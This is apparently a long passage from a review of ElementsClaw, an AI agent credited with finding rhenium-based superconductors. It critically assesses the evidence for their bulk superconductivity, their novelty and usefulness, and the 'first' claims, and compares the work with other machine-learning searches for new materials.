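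The correction is approximate because the formula assumes a solid cylinder, and the capsule held powder with gaps between the grains. If the grains were well-separated spheres, N would be one third for each, and the reading of −0.75 would become −0.60, close to the cylinder result. The choice of volume could matter more. Converting the instrument's signal to a susceptibility requires the volume of the metal, and using the volume of the whole capsule would make the shielding look weaker than it is.

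Even after correction for the sample's shape, a shielding measurement can overstate the superconducting fraction, because currents in a superconducting outer layer can shield a core that does not superconduct. Physicists therefore often cool the sample again in a steady field and measure how much field it expels. This value is usually lower and tends to underestimate the superconducting volume, because defects trap some of the field. Li and colleagues describe only the shielding measurement, made in an oscillating field.

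### Evidence for bulk superconductivity

A claim that a whole material superconducts normally rests on several independent measurements. Zero resistance and strong shielding come first, and physicists usually add the heat capacity, the energy needed to warm the sample by one degree. In a metal at low temperature, the electrons contribute γT to it, where γ is a constant for the material. At Tc this contribution jumps, and for a weakly coupled conventional superconductor the size of the jump is

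ΔC = 1.43 γTc

Every part of a sample contributes to its heat capacity, so a thin superconducting surface layer or impurity network cannot produce the full jump at the transition. If only half the metal superconducts, the jump is about half as large.

Physicists also repeat the measurements in stronger magnetic fields to find the critical fields. In most superconducting compounds and alloys, the field starts to enter the material at the lower critical field, and superconductivity ends at the upper one. If the drop in resistance moves steadily to lower temperatures as the field increases, it is unlikely to have a cause other than superconductivity. The upper critical field also determines whether the material could be useful in a magnet.

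| Evidence | What it adds | What Li and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Zero resistance | a continuous superconducting path | values for four compounds, curves for two |
| Magnetic shielding | approximate share of the sample | all six compounds, corrected for shape |
| Field expelled on cooling | a check against superconducting skins | not reported |
| Heat capacity | proof that most of the metal takes part | not reported |
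| Critical fields | behaviour in a magnetic field | not reported |
| Chemical analysis | the actual composition | not reported |

The corrected shielding fractions range from 94% for HfZrRe4 to 3% for Hf21Re25. There is no agreed minimum for calling a superconductor bulk, but a fraction above 90% is strong evidence of bulk superconductivity, while 3% is not. The team attributes the signal from Zr2VRe3 to an impurity because its fraction is so small, about 0.3% in the main text and 1% in the supplement.

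Hf21Re25 may still be a bulk superconductor. Its magnetic transition begins at 2.5 K, and if the measurement stopped near 2 K, as the one on Zr4VRe7 apparently did, the transition may have been far from complete. Measuring it again at 0.5 K, which requires a different type of refrigerator, would show whether the superconducting fraction keeps growing.

Even a complete heat-capacity jump would not identify the compound responsible. ZrRe2 is also a superconductor, and its X-ray pattern should look much like that of Zr3ScRe8. If the scandium were unevenly distributed, regions close to ZrRe2 in composition could contribute to the signal. Mapping the elements across a polished surface with an electron microscope could rule this out, and many alloy laboratories have a microscope that can do it.

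## How new and how useful the four superconductors are

Researchers may call a superconductor "new" because nobody had made the compound before, or because its formula was known but the arrangement of its atoms was not. They may also call it new when chemists had known the compound, perhaps for decades, but nobody had reported that it superconducts.

According to Chang, DAMO said ElementsClaw had found "four previously unknown compounds". That is wrong for Hf21Re25, which the agent took from a database of crystals that chemists had already made. The other three are variations on ZrRe2, a superconductor physicists had studied in detail. Their exact compositions are probably new, but many chemists would hesitate to call them new compounds.

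### Variations on ZrRe2

The link to ZrRe2 is easier to see with each formula scaled to two rhenium atoms. HfZrRe4 becomes Hf0.5Zr0.5Re2, and Zr3ScRe8 becomes Zr0.75Sc0.25Re2.

| Formula in the paper | Rewritten | Change from ZrRe2 |
|---|---|---|
| HfZr3Re8 | Hf0.25Zr0.75Re2 | hafnium for a quarter of the zirconium |
| HfZrRe4 | Hf0.5Zr0.5Re2 | hafnium for half of the zirconium |
| Hf3ZrRe8 | Hf0.75Zr0.25Re2 | hafnium for three quarters of the zirconium |
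| Zr3ScRe8 | Zr0.75Sc0.25Re2 | scandium for a quarter of the zirconium |
| Zr4VRe7 | Zr(Re0.875V0.125)2 | vanadium for an eighth of the rhenium |
| Zr2VRe3 (failed) | Zr(Re0.75V0.25)2 | vanadium for a quarter of the rhenium |

ZrRe2 is a Laves phase, one of a large family of metals with the formula AB2, in which large A atoms sit in the cavities of a network of smaller B atoms. It has the MgZn2 structure, for which Gießelmann, Pöttgen and Janka (2023), in *Laves phases*, count more than 2,000 database entries alone, many of them with three elements. Mixing hafnium and zirconium in a Laves phase is also an old technique. In the 1970s, metallurgists combined the superconductors HfV2 and ZrV2 and reached a Tc of about 10 K, slightly higher than either parent's.

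ElementsClaw's laboratory team probably knew ZrRe2 well. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weakly Coupled Type-II Superconductivity in a Laves compound ZrRe2*, made it by arc melting and found a magnetic transition at 6.16 K. The paper's last author, Shifeng Jin, is almost certainly the physicist who later supervised the laboratory work on ElementsClaw. The agent's ranking of elements therefore led the team to a pair of metals that one of its senior members had published on two years earlier. The published dialogue doesn't show whether that experience influenced the user's requests.

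Yu and colleagues also calculated that the electrons carrying the current in ZrRe2 come mainly from rhenium, and they attributed the superconductivity to those electrons. The rule the team later used to choose Zr3ScRe8, which was to leave the rhenium atoms in place, fits both this result and the experience with vanadium.

### Between the parents or beyond them

If the new materials are mixtures, the obvious comparison is with their two parent compounds. *Time-reversal symmetry breaking in frustrated superconductor Re2Hf* (Mandal, Kataria and colleagues, 2022) reports a Tc of 5.7 K for HfRe2 from magnetic measurements. *Density of states and superconductivity in ScTc2 and ScRe2* (Stewart, Cort and Szklarz, 1982) reports 0.93 K for ScRe2. The last column below gives the average of the parents' Tc values, weighted by their shares in the mixture.

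| Composition | Measured Tc | Weighted average of the parents |
|---|---|---|
| ZrRe2 | 6.2 K | – |
| Hf0.25Zr0.75Re2 | 5.9 K | 6.0 K |
| Hf0.5Zr0.5Re2 | 5.9 K | 5.9 K |
| Hf0.75Zr0.25Re2 | 5.7 K | 5.8 K |
| HfRe2 | 5.7 K | – |
| Zr0.75Sc0.25Re2 | 6.5 K | 4.9 K |
| ScRe2 | 0.9 K | – |

The three hafnium mixtures have Tc values between those of ZrRe2 and HfRe2, within about 0.15 K of the average. Anyone who had read the two earlier papers could have predicted these values by taking that average, with a smaller error than Elements-T usually has.

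Zr3ScRe8 is more interesting, because ScRe2 has such a low Tc that adding scandium to ZrRe2 should lower its Tc. Instead, scandium seems to raise it by 0.3 to 0.4 K, measured either by the magnetic transition (6.5 K against 6.16 K) or by the temperature at which the resistance starts to fall (6.8 K against 6.44 K). That would make Zr3ScRe8 a slightly better superconductor than either parent. But samples of the same compound made in different furnaces can easily differ by a few tenths of a kelvin, and the team did not melt pure ZrRe2 for comparison among its eight compositions.

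The record for a Laves phase is also much higher. Stewart and colleagues give it as 10.9 K, in ScTc2, whose technetium is radioactive.

ZrSc3Re8, another of the team's five suggestions, would be a sharper test of Elements-T. The model predicts a Tc above 9 K, although the compound is three quarters of the way from ZrRe2 to ScRe2 and the weighted average of their Tcs is only 2.2 K. A measurement near 9 K would be impressive, while one near 2 K would suggest that the model had almost entirely missed the effect of scandium.

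Counting outer electrons, as in Matthias's rule of thumb, gives a rough explanation for both the scandium and vanadium results. Scandium has three outer electrons, zirconium four, vanadium five and rhenium seven.

| Compound | Outer electrons per atom | Tc |
|---|---|---|
| ZrRe2 | 6.00 | 6.2 K |
| Zr3ScRe8 | 5.92 | 6.5 K |
| Zr4VRe7 | 5.83 | 3.5 K |
| Zr2VRe3 | 5.67 | none in bulk down to 2 K |
| ScRe2 | 5.67 | 0.9 K |

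Tc stays near its highest value down to about 5.9 electrons per atom and then drops quickly. Too few electrons may therefore be enough to explain why Zr2VRe3 failed to superconduct, without the magnetic vanadium atoms that Li and colleagues blame. Five compounds can't settle the question, particularly since vanadium replaces rhenium while scandium replaces zirconium. Measuring the magnetism of Zr2VRe3 above 10 K would help, because magnetic vanadium atoms should produce a clear signal there.

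It is harder to establish that nobody had measured these mixtures before. Yu and colleagues list several three-element superconducting Laves phases, none of which combines ZrRe2 with HfRe2 or ScRe2. But metallurgists surveyed many alloys between the 1950s and the 1970s, and some of their results appear only in printed tables. GPT-5.4 overlooked V3Pb in this kind of source.

### Zr4VRe7 and Hf21Re25

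Zr4VRe7 is the team's best claim to a new structure for a known formula. However, the formula was known only from a computer prediction by GNoME, which listed the wrong structure, so the agent corrected another model's prediction and not an experimental result. A metallurgist starting from ZrRe2 would naturally have guessed a hexagonal structure first.

Hf21Re25 was already a known compound, but nobody seems to have reported its superconductivity before. *Time-reversal symmetry breaking in Re-based superconductors* (2021), a review of rhenium compounds, describes the compound's physical properties as largely unknown, though it lists Tc values for most of its neighbours in the hafnium–rhenium system. The agent therefore found a real gap in the research.

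However, only about 3% of the team's Hf21Re25 sample shielded a magnetic field, so an impurity could be responsible. Leftover pure hafnium can't be the cause, but hafnium that has dissolved some rhenium has a much higher Tc. The review gives 1.7 K for an alloy with one rhenium atom in eight. The team melted this sample with extra hafnium, so such an alloy may well have formed. Its Tc would have to reach 2.5 K to explain the signal, which is higher than the review's example but not by enough to rule this out.

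### The reported crystal structure

Yu et al. and Mandal et al. both use P6₃/mmc, the standard space group for the MgZn2 type, whereas the ElementsClaw paper uses P6/mmm. The similar labels describe different symmetries. Turning a P6/mmm crystal by 60 degrees around a particular axis leaves it unchanged, while a P6₃/mmc crystal must also shift by half the height of its cell.

This difference means that atomic ordering can't explain the P6/mmm label. When two elements that could share the same sites instead occupy them in a regular pattern, the crystal can lose symmetries but can't gain any. The MgZn2 type lacks the pure 60-degree rotation of P6/mmm, so no ordering of zirconium, hafnium, scandium or vanadium on its sites could produce that symmetry. Gießelmann and colleagues list several ordered and distorted versions of MgZn2, none in P6/mmm. Either the new compounds have a different structure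 from ZrRe2, which would be a much bigger discovery than the paper claims, or the label is wrong. A wrong label is much more likely, because Li and colleagues use the same label for the parent phase.

The correct symmetry also affects whether the compounds are ordered. An ordered HfZrRe4 is possible in principle. MnCu4In has the same type of formula, with manganese and indium on separate sites, and its space group, P6₃mc, is less symmetric than P6₃/mmc. Such ordering would change the heights of the X-ray peaks without adding new ones. Hafnium has 32 more electrons than zirconium, so a careful refinement should be able to detect the ordering.

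The team's X-ray fit for Zr3ScRe8 has hexagonal symmetry, which implies that the scandium atoms are placed randomly. If they were ordered within the 12-atom cell, the crystal would be trigonal. The same argument applies to Zr4VRe7, which has one vanadium atom among eight rhenium sites.

An earlier version of the paper calls three of the six compounds solid solutions, and the number of compounds in a solid solution is largely arbitrary. The agent's 12-atom grid allowed three compositions between ZrRe2 and HfRe2, while a 24-atom grid would have allowed seven. It was therefore reasonable for DAMO to count the three hafnium mixtures as one material.

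### The dispute over A-Lab and GNoME

Similar objections followed two well-known projects from 2023. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, announced 43 new materials, later reduced to 41, and GNoME predicted hundreds of thousands of stable crystals. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Josh Leeman and colleagues examined each of A-Lab's products and concluded that none was a new material. They argued that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds that the software had misidentified as the ordered ones a model had predicted. They also considered A-Lab's automated analysis of X-ray data unreliable.

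In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence of compounds on GNoME's list that were novel, credible and useful at once. Many entries were small variations on known materials, and thousands contained rare radioactive elements.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, accepted that a human could analyse the X-ray data better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Google DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed out that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the crystals GNoME predicted. That is a good answer to doubts about whether the predicted crystals are stable, but it does less to answer Cheetham and Seshadri's complaint that few of the predictions are interesting.

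The point about disorder applies strongly to ElementsClaw because the agent can only propose ordered crystals, and five of the six superconductors probably came out of the furnace as random mixtures. Gießelmann and colleagues describe the same confusion in the literature on Laves phases. They question whether the more than 1,000 database entries that assign three-element compounds to the plain MgZn2 type are all correct, because some of the compounds may be ordered and others mixed.

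Two differences favour ElementsClaw, however. Leeman and colleagues could often point to an earlier report of the exact disordered material, whereas for the rhenium mixtures only the parent compounds have clearly been reported. Superconductivity also doesn't require ordered atoms. If a sample of HfZrRe4 shields 94% of its volume from a magnetic field, it superconducts, whether or not its hafnium atoms form a pattern. Disorder therefore weakens the claim that a generative model designed a specific crystal, but has little effect on the claim that the team made a superconducting metal.

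### Practical value

None of the four looks useful for magnets or power cables. Ordinary liquid helium, at 4.2 K, is too warm for Zr4VRe7 and Hf21Re25 to superconduct. The other two would superconduct in it, but would stop if they warmed by only about 2 K.

Niobium–titanium, the alloy in hospital scanners, has a Tc of about 10 K and stays superconducting at 4.2 K in fields of up to roughly 10 tesla. Li and colleagues give no field limit for their compounds, but ZrRe2 provides a guide. Yu and colleagues estimate that it could withstand 12.8 tesla at absolute zero, but their formula for how this limit falls with warming gives less than 4.5 tesla at 4.2 K. Manufacturers can also draw niobium–titanium into long, fine wires, whereas Laves phases are usually brittle at room temperature.

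Cost is an even bigger obstacle. Rhenium is one of the rarest metals in the Earth's crust and has typically cost about $1,000 a kilogram or more, many times the price of niobium. It makes up 55% of the weight of Hf21Re25 and 82% of that of Zr3ScRe8. The world produces around 60 tonnes of rhenium a year, most of which goes into jet engines, and all of it would make only about 70 tonnes of Zr3ScRe8.

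A superconductor with a low Tc can still be useful. Aluminium superconducts only below 1.2 K, yet it is the standard metal for superconducting quantum circuits because it forms a thin, reliable insulating oxide. Rhenium mixtures would need a comparable advantage, and nothing in the published measurements suggests one.

The four superconductors may be most useful to physicists. Mandal and colleagues fired muons, short-lived particles that are sensitive to magnetic fields, into HfRe2 and detected weak fields that appeared inside it as it became superconducting. Conventional pairing doesn't produce such fields. Yu and colleagues suspect that ZrRe2 might also be unconventional because its limiting magnetic field is unusually high, although their other measurements fit ordinary weak coupling. Experimenters could use a series of mixtures ranging from one compound to the other to see where the effect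 begins. Unconventional pairing would also matter for Elements-T, whose training relied on a formula that assumes conventional pairing.

### The case for the result as a test of a method

Li and colleagues call the work a "demanding proof-of-concept" and don't base their argument on the materials themselves. They concede that Hf21Re25 is not a high-performance superconductor, although elsewhere in the paper they credit the framework with identifying "high-performance materials". As a test, the result looks good at first, because six of the seven compositions the agent recommended superconducted and the one it rejected proved unstable.

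The test lacks a comparison. Five of the six successes are close relatives of ZrRe2, and someone who replaced a little of its zirconium or rhenium without AI would probably have had a similar success rate. The exception, Hf21Re25, has its own structure, so nobody could have estimated its Tc by averaging those of two parent compounds, and the agent picked it out of a large database. This makes it the best evidence that the method can find something unexpected, but it also has the weakest proof of superconductivity.

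All the measurements in the paper come from a single laboratory. The hafnium mixtures have some indirect outside support, because their values are consistent with the Tc that Mandal's group in India measured for HfRe2. Zr3ScRe8 and Hf21Re25 have no such check. Other groups could repeat the work fairly easily, because each sample needs only a few grams of metal and an arc furnace.

The team could also fill the gaps in its evidence with methods Jin's group has already used. In its 2024 study of ZrRe2, the group reported both critical fields and a heat-capacity measurement showing that about 97% of the sample superconducted.

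## Other AI searches for superconductors and new materials

Before Li and colleagues posted their paper in April 2026, three teams had used machine learning to choose materials, made them in a laboratory and reported new superconductors. All three used simpler software, without a language model to plan the search and call tools.

### Searches that reached the laboratory

In *Closed-loop machine learning for discovery of novel superconductors*, Pogue, New and colleagues (2022) trained a model on the formulas and measured temperatures in SuperCon, without crystal structures. They applied it to two large databases of computed materials, and experts picked the most promising candidates to make. The team then added its results, including the failures, to the training data and retrained the model. It ran this loop four times and tested fewer than 100 compounds, while ElementsClaw ran its loop once.

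The main result was a superconducting phase near 9 K in the zirconium–indium–nickel system. Pogue and colleagues did not determine the phase's formula, and they may not have been the first to see it. Another group reported superconductivity at 9 K in ZrNi2In at a 2004 conference, but Pogue and colleagues could not find a published paper on it. Pogue's team argues that its phase is a different one, because nearly pure ZrNi2In gave only a weak signal.

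Pogue and colleagues say that their loop more than doubled the success rate of an earlier Japanese survey, which found superconductivity in about 3% of more than 1,000 compounds. Their count includes five known superconductors that were missing from their training data. With only the new phase counted, the rate is just over 1%. But they had removed candidates too similar to known superconductors, which makes the task much harder than modifying ZrRe2.

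*Developing a Complete AI-Accelerated Workflow for Superconductor Discovery* (Gibson, Hire and colleagues, 2025) describes BEE-NET, a network from a University of Florida group. It takes a more physical approach by predicting α²F(ω), the coupling at each vibration frequency, from which the standard formula gives Tc. Its average error against calculated Tc values was 1.20 K with only the crystal structure as input, and 0.87 K with a rough calculation of the vibrations added. Elements-T's average error from the structure alone is lower, at 0.992 K, but the test sets differ.

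The Florida group started from about 1.3 million structures, most of them made by swapping elements in known crystals. After several rounds of filtering, DFT calculations confirmed a Tc above 5 K for 741. The group made two of these, Be2HfNb2 and Be2Hf2Nb, which superconduct at 4.24 K and 3.18 K. Both are versions of a known superconductor, Be2Nb3, with hafnium in place of some niobium. X-ray data showed that the hafnium in Be2Hf2Nb was spread over two kinds of site instead of filling one. Alibaba's partners later did something very similar with rhenium.

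Prakash, Gibson and colleagues (2025), at the same university, then tried a generative model in *Guided Diffusion for the Discovery of New Superconductors*. They trained DiffCSP, the generator on which Elements-G is based, on about two million crystals and steered it towards a chosen Tc. It produced 200,000 structures, of which 34,027 were distinct and new, and DFT calculations predicted a Tc above 5 K for 773 of them. The group made 18, and nine superconducted above 4.2 K, the highest at 9.7 K.

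X-ray measurements then showed that the furnace had mostly produced random alloys or mixtures of known phases instead of the predicted crystals. The 9.7 K sample, Nb2TaZr, was a random alloy, and niobium–zirconium alloys were already known to have a Tc of 8 to 11 K. Re4TaZr had a predicted Tc of 18.7 K but a measured Tc of 5.25 K. It contained ZrRe2, the parent of most of Alibaba's compounds. The two candidates that DFT rated most stable were also random alloys and showed no superconductivity above 4.2 K.

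The Florida group responded by changing the generator. *Towards Experimentally Realizable Superconductors with Disorder-Aware Guided Diffusion* (2026), from November, guides it by both disorder and Tc, screens for compounds suited to arc melting, and uses plain element substitution as a baseline. ElementsClaw has no equivalent of the disorder guidance or the substitution baseline.

The best-documented new superconductors come from SuperC, an international consortium coordinated by Aalto University in Finland. *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2* (Albu Mustaf, Sajilesh and colleagues, 2025) describes two metals in which ruthenium atoms form a kagome lattice. The consortium used machine learning to screen the whole family of compounds with this structure, then performed detailed calculations. Physicists at Rice University in Texas made the samples.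 The work has since appeared in *Physical Review Research*, according to Aalto University's *Researchers identify new superconductors, unlocking process that could yield thousands more*.

YRu3B2 superconducts at 0.81 K and LuRu3B2 at 0.95 K, well below any of Alibaba's compounds, but the evidence for their superconductivity is much stronger. The Rice team measured resistance, magnetisation, critical fields and heat capacity, and found corrected shielding fractions of nearly 100% and 90%. The heat-capacity jumps were 1.1 and 1.26 times γTc, reasonably close to the textbook 1.43. Of the six rhenium compounds, only HfZrRe4 and Zr3ScRe8 shield more than 90% of their volume, and two of the others shield only 24%. Li and colleagues report no heat capacity for any of the six. A group in Gdańsk also reported superconductivity in the yttrium compound, in *YRu3B2* (2025), but no second laboratory has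 yet reported on the rhenium compounds.

The SuperC screen filtered out crystals whose calculated vibrations suggested that they might be unstable at low temperature. This filter is sensible on average, but it at first rejected LuRu3B2, which is a real superconductor.

### Searches that stopped at the computer

In an earlier Renmin University project, *InvDesFlow* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025, *Chinese Physics Letters*), the team trained a generator on just 105 superconductors with calculated Tc values. It yielded 74 candidates with a predicted Tc of at least 15 K. The team ran full DFT calculations on three, which supported two of them, B5CN2 (15.9 K at normal pressure) and B4CN3 (24.1 K at 5 GPa). B5CN2 has a moderate λ of 0.61, but its light atoms vibrate fast. Solving the formula for ω_log gives about 660 K, more than three times the value for the example metal used earlier.

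Both compounds would superconduct at well above Zr3ScRe8's temperature if they exist, but the team reports no attempt to make them. InvDesFlow also adds newly found candidates to its training data. Their superconductivity has only been calculated, so this feedback loop can reinforce a mistake that laboratory tests would have caught.

Other groups have automated the extraction of superconductor data from papers. Itani and colleagues used language models to build a database of 78,203 records. They also fine-tuned such models to classify superconductors, predict Tc and propose new formulas. They applied the predictors to the GNoME collection and identified unreported materials with a predicted Tc above 10 K, which they describe as unverified. In November 2026, *Machine-accelerated extraction of experimental superconducting parameters for physical insight and prediction* added another such database,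 covering thousands of materials, and its own predictions.

NanoTerasu's *Tohoku University and Fujitsu Use AI to Discover Promising New Superconducting Material* (December 2025) describes software that searched measurements of a superconductor for causal relationships. The researchers used it to study how the material works. The software did not discover the material, so the headline could easily mislead.

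*Generating is not discovering* (Inácio, 2026) counts eleven public lists of AI-proposed superconductors and argues that the field has enough candidates but too little capacity to judge them. Inácio works at a small company in São Paulo and built a program that checks a crystal for the magnetic kind of pairing thought to operate in cuprates and iron-based materials. After two corrections, the program gave the expected answer for six known superconductors. Among 1,248 structures from Microsoft's generator MatterGen, it found none that was new and stable and had a suitable pattern of atoms. The program finds nothing for conventional superconductors such as niobium, so it can't be used to judge the rhenium compounds.

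### The results side by side

The last three columns cover laboratory work only.

| Search | Steps automated | Screened | Made | Superconducting | Best Tc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pogue and colleagues | prediction, retraining on results | two databases | under 100 | 1 new phase | about 9 K |
| Gibson and colleagues | substitution, prediction | 1.3 million | 2 | 2 | 4.24 K |
| Han and colleagues | generation, prediction | 74 shortlisted | 0 | – | – |
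| Prakash and colleagues | generation, prediction | 200,000 | 18 | 9, mostly as other phases | 9.7 K |
| Albu Mustaf and colleagues | prediction | one kagome family | 2 | 2 | 0.95 K |
| Itani and colleagues | reading, prediction, new formulas | GNoME | 0 | – | – |
| Li and colleagues | generation, prediction, reading, use of tools | 2.4 million | 8 | 6 | 6.5 K |

Of these searches, ElementsClaw automates the most steps and has led to the most superconductors whose crystal structures roughly match the software's predictions. It did not find the superconductor with the highest Tc. People made the samples in all of the searches.

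The success rates are hard to compare, partly because the tests differ. Prakash and colleagues first checked each sample with a ten-minute test that detects superconductivity only above 4.2 K. Zr4VRe7 and Hf21Re25 would have failed that test, which would have lowered ElementsClaw's score from six of seven recommended compositions to four. The choice of targets matters even more. Gibson and colleagues picked compounds with a known superconducting parent and succeeded both times.

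Almost everyone's predictions ran high, including when the intended compound did form:

| Compound | Predicted Tc | Measured Tc |
|---|---|---|
| Be2HfNb2 | 7.5 K | 4.24 K |
| Be2Hf2Nb | 14.9 K | 3.18 K |
| LuRu3B2 | 1.88 K | 0.95 K |
| YRu3B2 | 3.37 K | 0.81 K |
| Zr3ScRe8 | above 9 K | 6.5 K |
| Hf21Re25 | 6.9 K | 2.5 K |

Picking the highest predictions from a long list explains some of this, and the repulsion term μ* probably explains some more. Gibson and colleagues recalculated their two compounds with a finer grid and μ* = 0.21, the value that reproduces the measured Tc of Be2Nb3. The predictions fell to 5.1 K and 9.3 K. This μ* is unusually large and may be compensating for other errors. In the earlier example of a metal with λ = 0.80, raising μ* from 0.10 to 0.21 would cut the predicted Tc from 9.4 K to 3.5 K. Elements-T was trained on calculations that used 0.09, so many of the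 predicted temperatures for the 68,000 candidates are probably too high.

The ElementsClaw sweep did not check whether its candidates were stable against small vibrations, and the Florida work also suggests how many might fail that check. Of the roughly 3,300 metals from existing databases that passed Gibson and colleagues' fast filter for Tc, only about 1,000 were stable. Prakash and colleagues found a similar share among generated crystals, 1,818 out of 6,173. Both studies allowed in less stable crystals than most of Alibaba's, and LuRu3B2 shows that the check can be wrong. Even so, it would not be surprising if half or more of the 68,000 candidates failed.

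### GNoME, MatterGen and A-Lab

Li and colleagues write that the field moved from prediction, with GNoME, to generation, with MatterGen, and now faces a "decision problem" because models propose millions of crystals and someone has to choose which to make. They describe ElementsClaw as complementary to A-Lab, which automated the synthesis.

The "Comparison and Discussion" section in the supplement to the ElementsClaw paper only compares the design of Elements with those of EquiformerV2, DiffCSP and MatterGen. It does not mention BEE-NET, the kagome search or any other search for superconductors.

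GNoME now serves mainly as a data source for other projects. Inácio gives its size as 2.2 million predicted structures, of which Google DeepMind released about 380,000. The searches by Han, Itani and Li all draw on it. A-Lab's claim to have made new materials is still disputed, and *Nature* published an author correction to its paper on 19 January 2026.

MatterGen, which Microsoft published in *Nature* in 2025, has one well-known laboratory result, TaCr2O6. The team used the model to generate materials with a target stiffness and had this one made. Its measured stiffness was within 20% of the target, but tantalum and chromium shared sites at random, so the sample was not the ordered crystal that the model had generated. The Florida group also found a difference between the predicted material and the one made, and the same problem probably affects five of the six rhenium compounds.

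Every team in the table had to decide which candidates to pursue. Prakash and colleagues cut 773 candidates to 18 with hand-written rules, keeping only three-element materials that were easy to melt, contained no technetium, and were not variants of a well-studied family. In ElementsClaw, a user supplied similar rules in conversation. The agent also checked the literature on over a thousand materials, a step the other teams that made samples did not automate.

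### Agents and robot laboratories

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 have gone further than ElementsClaw in some respects. Tohoku University's *"DIVE" into Hydrogen Storage Materials Discovery with AI Agents* (February 2026) describes a group of agents that extracts data from the figures in more than 4,000 papers. The system uses the resulting database of over 30,000 entries to propose hydrogen-storage materials within minutes. The university reports that it extracts data 10 to 15% better than commercial models, but does not report making any new material in a laboratory.

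*A robot scientist that discovers quantum materials* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Qumus, a robot that connects language models to laboratory equipment and does the physical work that ElementsClaw leaves to people. Qumus ran the whole cycle from hypothesis to analysis without human intervention, and made graphene and atomically thin transistors. Graphene was already known, so this demonstrates laboratory skill more than discovery.

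Periodic Labs, founded in 2025, wants to combine the two. Its founders are Liam Fedus, formerly of OpenAI, and Ekin Doğuş Çubuk, who led the work behind GNoME. Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs* describes a laboratory for powder synthesis and calls a high-temperature superconductor the company's "north star". In its launch statement, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), the company points out that autonomous laboratories produce negative results, which scientists seldom publish. More negative results, especially for magnetic metals, would have helped Elements-C.

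Robot laboratories still need people to look after them. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes systems that run around the clock in fields from battery chemistry to cancer treatment, and reports doubts about whether their results can be trusted.

### The claims to be first

DAMO called ElementsClaw the first AI agent for discovering superconductors, and Yu Rong called the four compounds the first confirmed superconductors that an AI agent had found. Neither claim appears in the paper's abstract, introduction or discussion.

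Whether Rong's claim is right depends largely on what "agent" means. If it only means AI, the claim is wrong by more than three years, because Pogue and colleagues announced "the first ML-guided discovery of a novel superconductor" in December 2022. Someone could reject that discovery because of the unidentified phase and the conference report from 2004, but the beryllium compounds from March 2025 and YRu3B2 from December 2025 would still contradict the claim.

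If "agent" means a language model that chooses actions and calls tools, Rong's claim is probably correct. BEE-NET and the kagome screen are fixed sequences of filters, and Itani's language models make predictions without running a search. None of the earlier confirmed superconductors came from an agent in this sense. The word "found" still overstates the agent's role, because people made many of the decisions.

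DAMO's broader claim is harder to check, because someone could have used an agent to search for superconductors and found none, or never published the work. General-purpose agents for materials research already existed, and users could have applied them to superconductors. It is safer to say that Li and colleagues reported the first laboratory-confirmed superconductors from a search that used a language-model agent. That is still a first, but a narrower one than most readers of the July headlines would have understood.

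### Batteries, catalysts and thermoelectrics

Li and colleagues expect the framework to "seamlessly pivot" to solid battery electrolytes, catalysts and thermoelectrics. A researcher would tell the agent to read the new field's literature, build a dataset and fine-tune Elements into new tools. The team fine-tuned Elements on 22 tasks, which is decent evidence that the network is versatile, but they tested the whole agent only on superconductors.

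Thermoelectrics look like the easiest case, because Elements-T already predicts several of the relevant properties. The usual figure of merit is

zT = S²σT / κ

where S is the Seebeck coefficient, σ the electrical conductivity, T the temperature and κ the thermal conductivity. Good materials often have an S of around 200 μV/K. The model's average error of 33 μV/K for positive carriers would then change S² by about a third. A larger problem is that the model predicts σ and the electrons' part of κ only after dividing both by τ, the average time between an electron's collisions. It predicts neither τ nor the heat that vibrations carry, which is often the larger part of κ in a good thermoelectric. Somebody would have to supply both.

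Solid electrolytes need to conduct ions, usually lithium, while blocking electrons. The accurate band gaps would help identify materials that block electrons. To study ion conduction, researchers normally simulate the atoms' motion over many thousands of steps, and the network's directly predicted forces are a drawback in these simulations. Elements also can't represent atomic sites that are only partly filled or that several elements share, which many of the best electrolytes have.

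Catalysts are even further from Elements' pretraining data, which come mainly from bulk crystals and separate molecules, because catalytic reactions happen when molecules stick to a surface. Elements' good results on the DPA-2 benchmark, which includes some mixed systems, suggest that fine-tuning could close part of the gap. SLAC (2026), a national laboratory in California, announced in October that it will lead a project on autonomous catalyst discovery for the US Department of Energy.

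Reading papers in another field would also require new rules, because much of ElementsClaw's prompt consists of warnings specific to superconductors. Superconductor papers are also unusually well suited to automated reading, because they usually state clearly whether a material superconducts and give one transition temperature. A catalyst's performance depends on how the chemist prepared it and on the reaction conditions, so two papers can report very different numbers for the same formula. DIVE shows that agents can collect data in another field, but its makers designed it for hydrogen storage.

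Candidate materials also have to be made. *Material Discovery Bench*, from the company Discovered Materials, tested seven language models on finding insulators that conduct heat well for use in computer chips. All seven found candidates that passed the calculations, and the best model averaged four per run, but only one candidate had a plausible synthesis route. ElementsClaw avoided this difficulty because it ended up with metals that can be melted together in an arc furnace, a method that would be little help with most battery electrolytes or catalysts.
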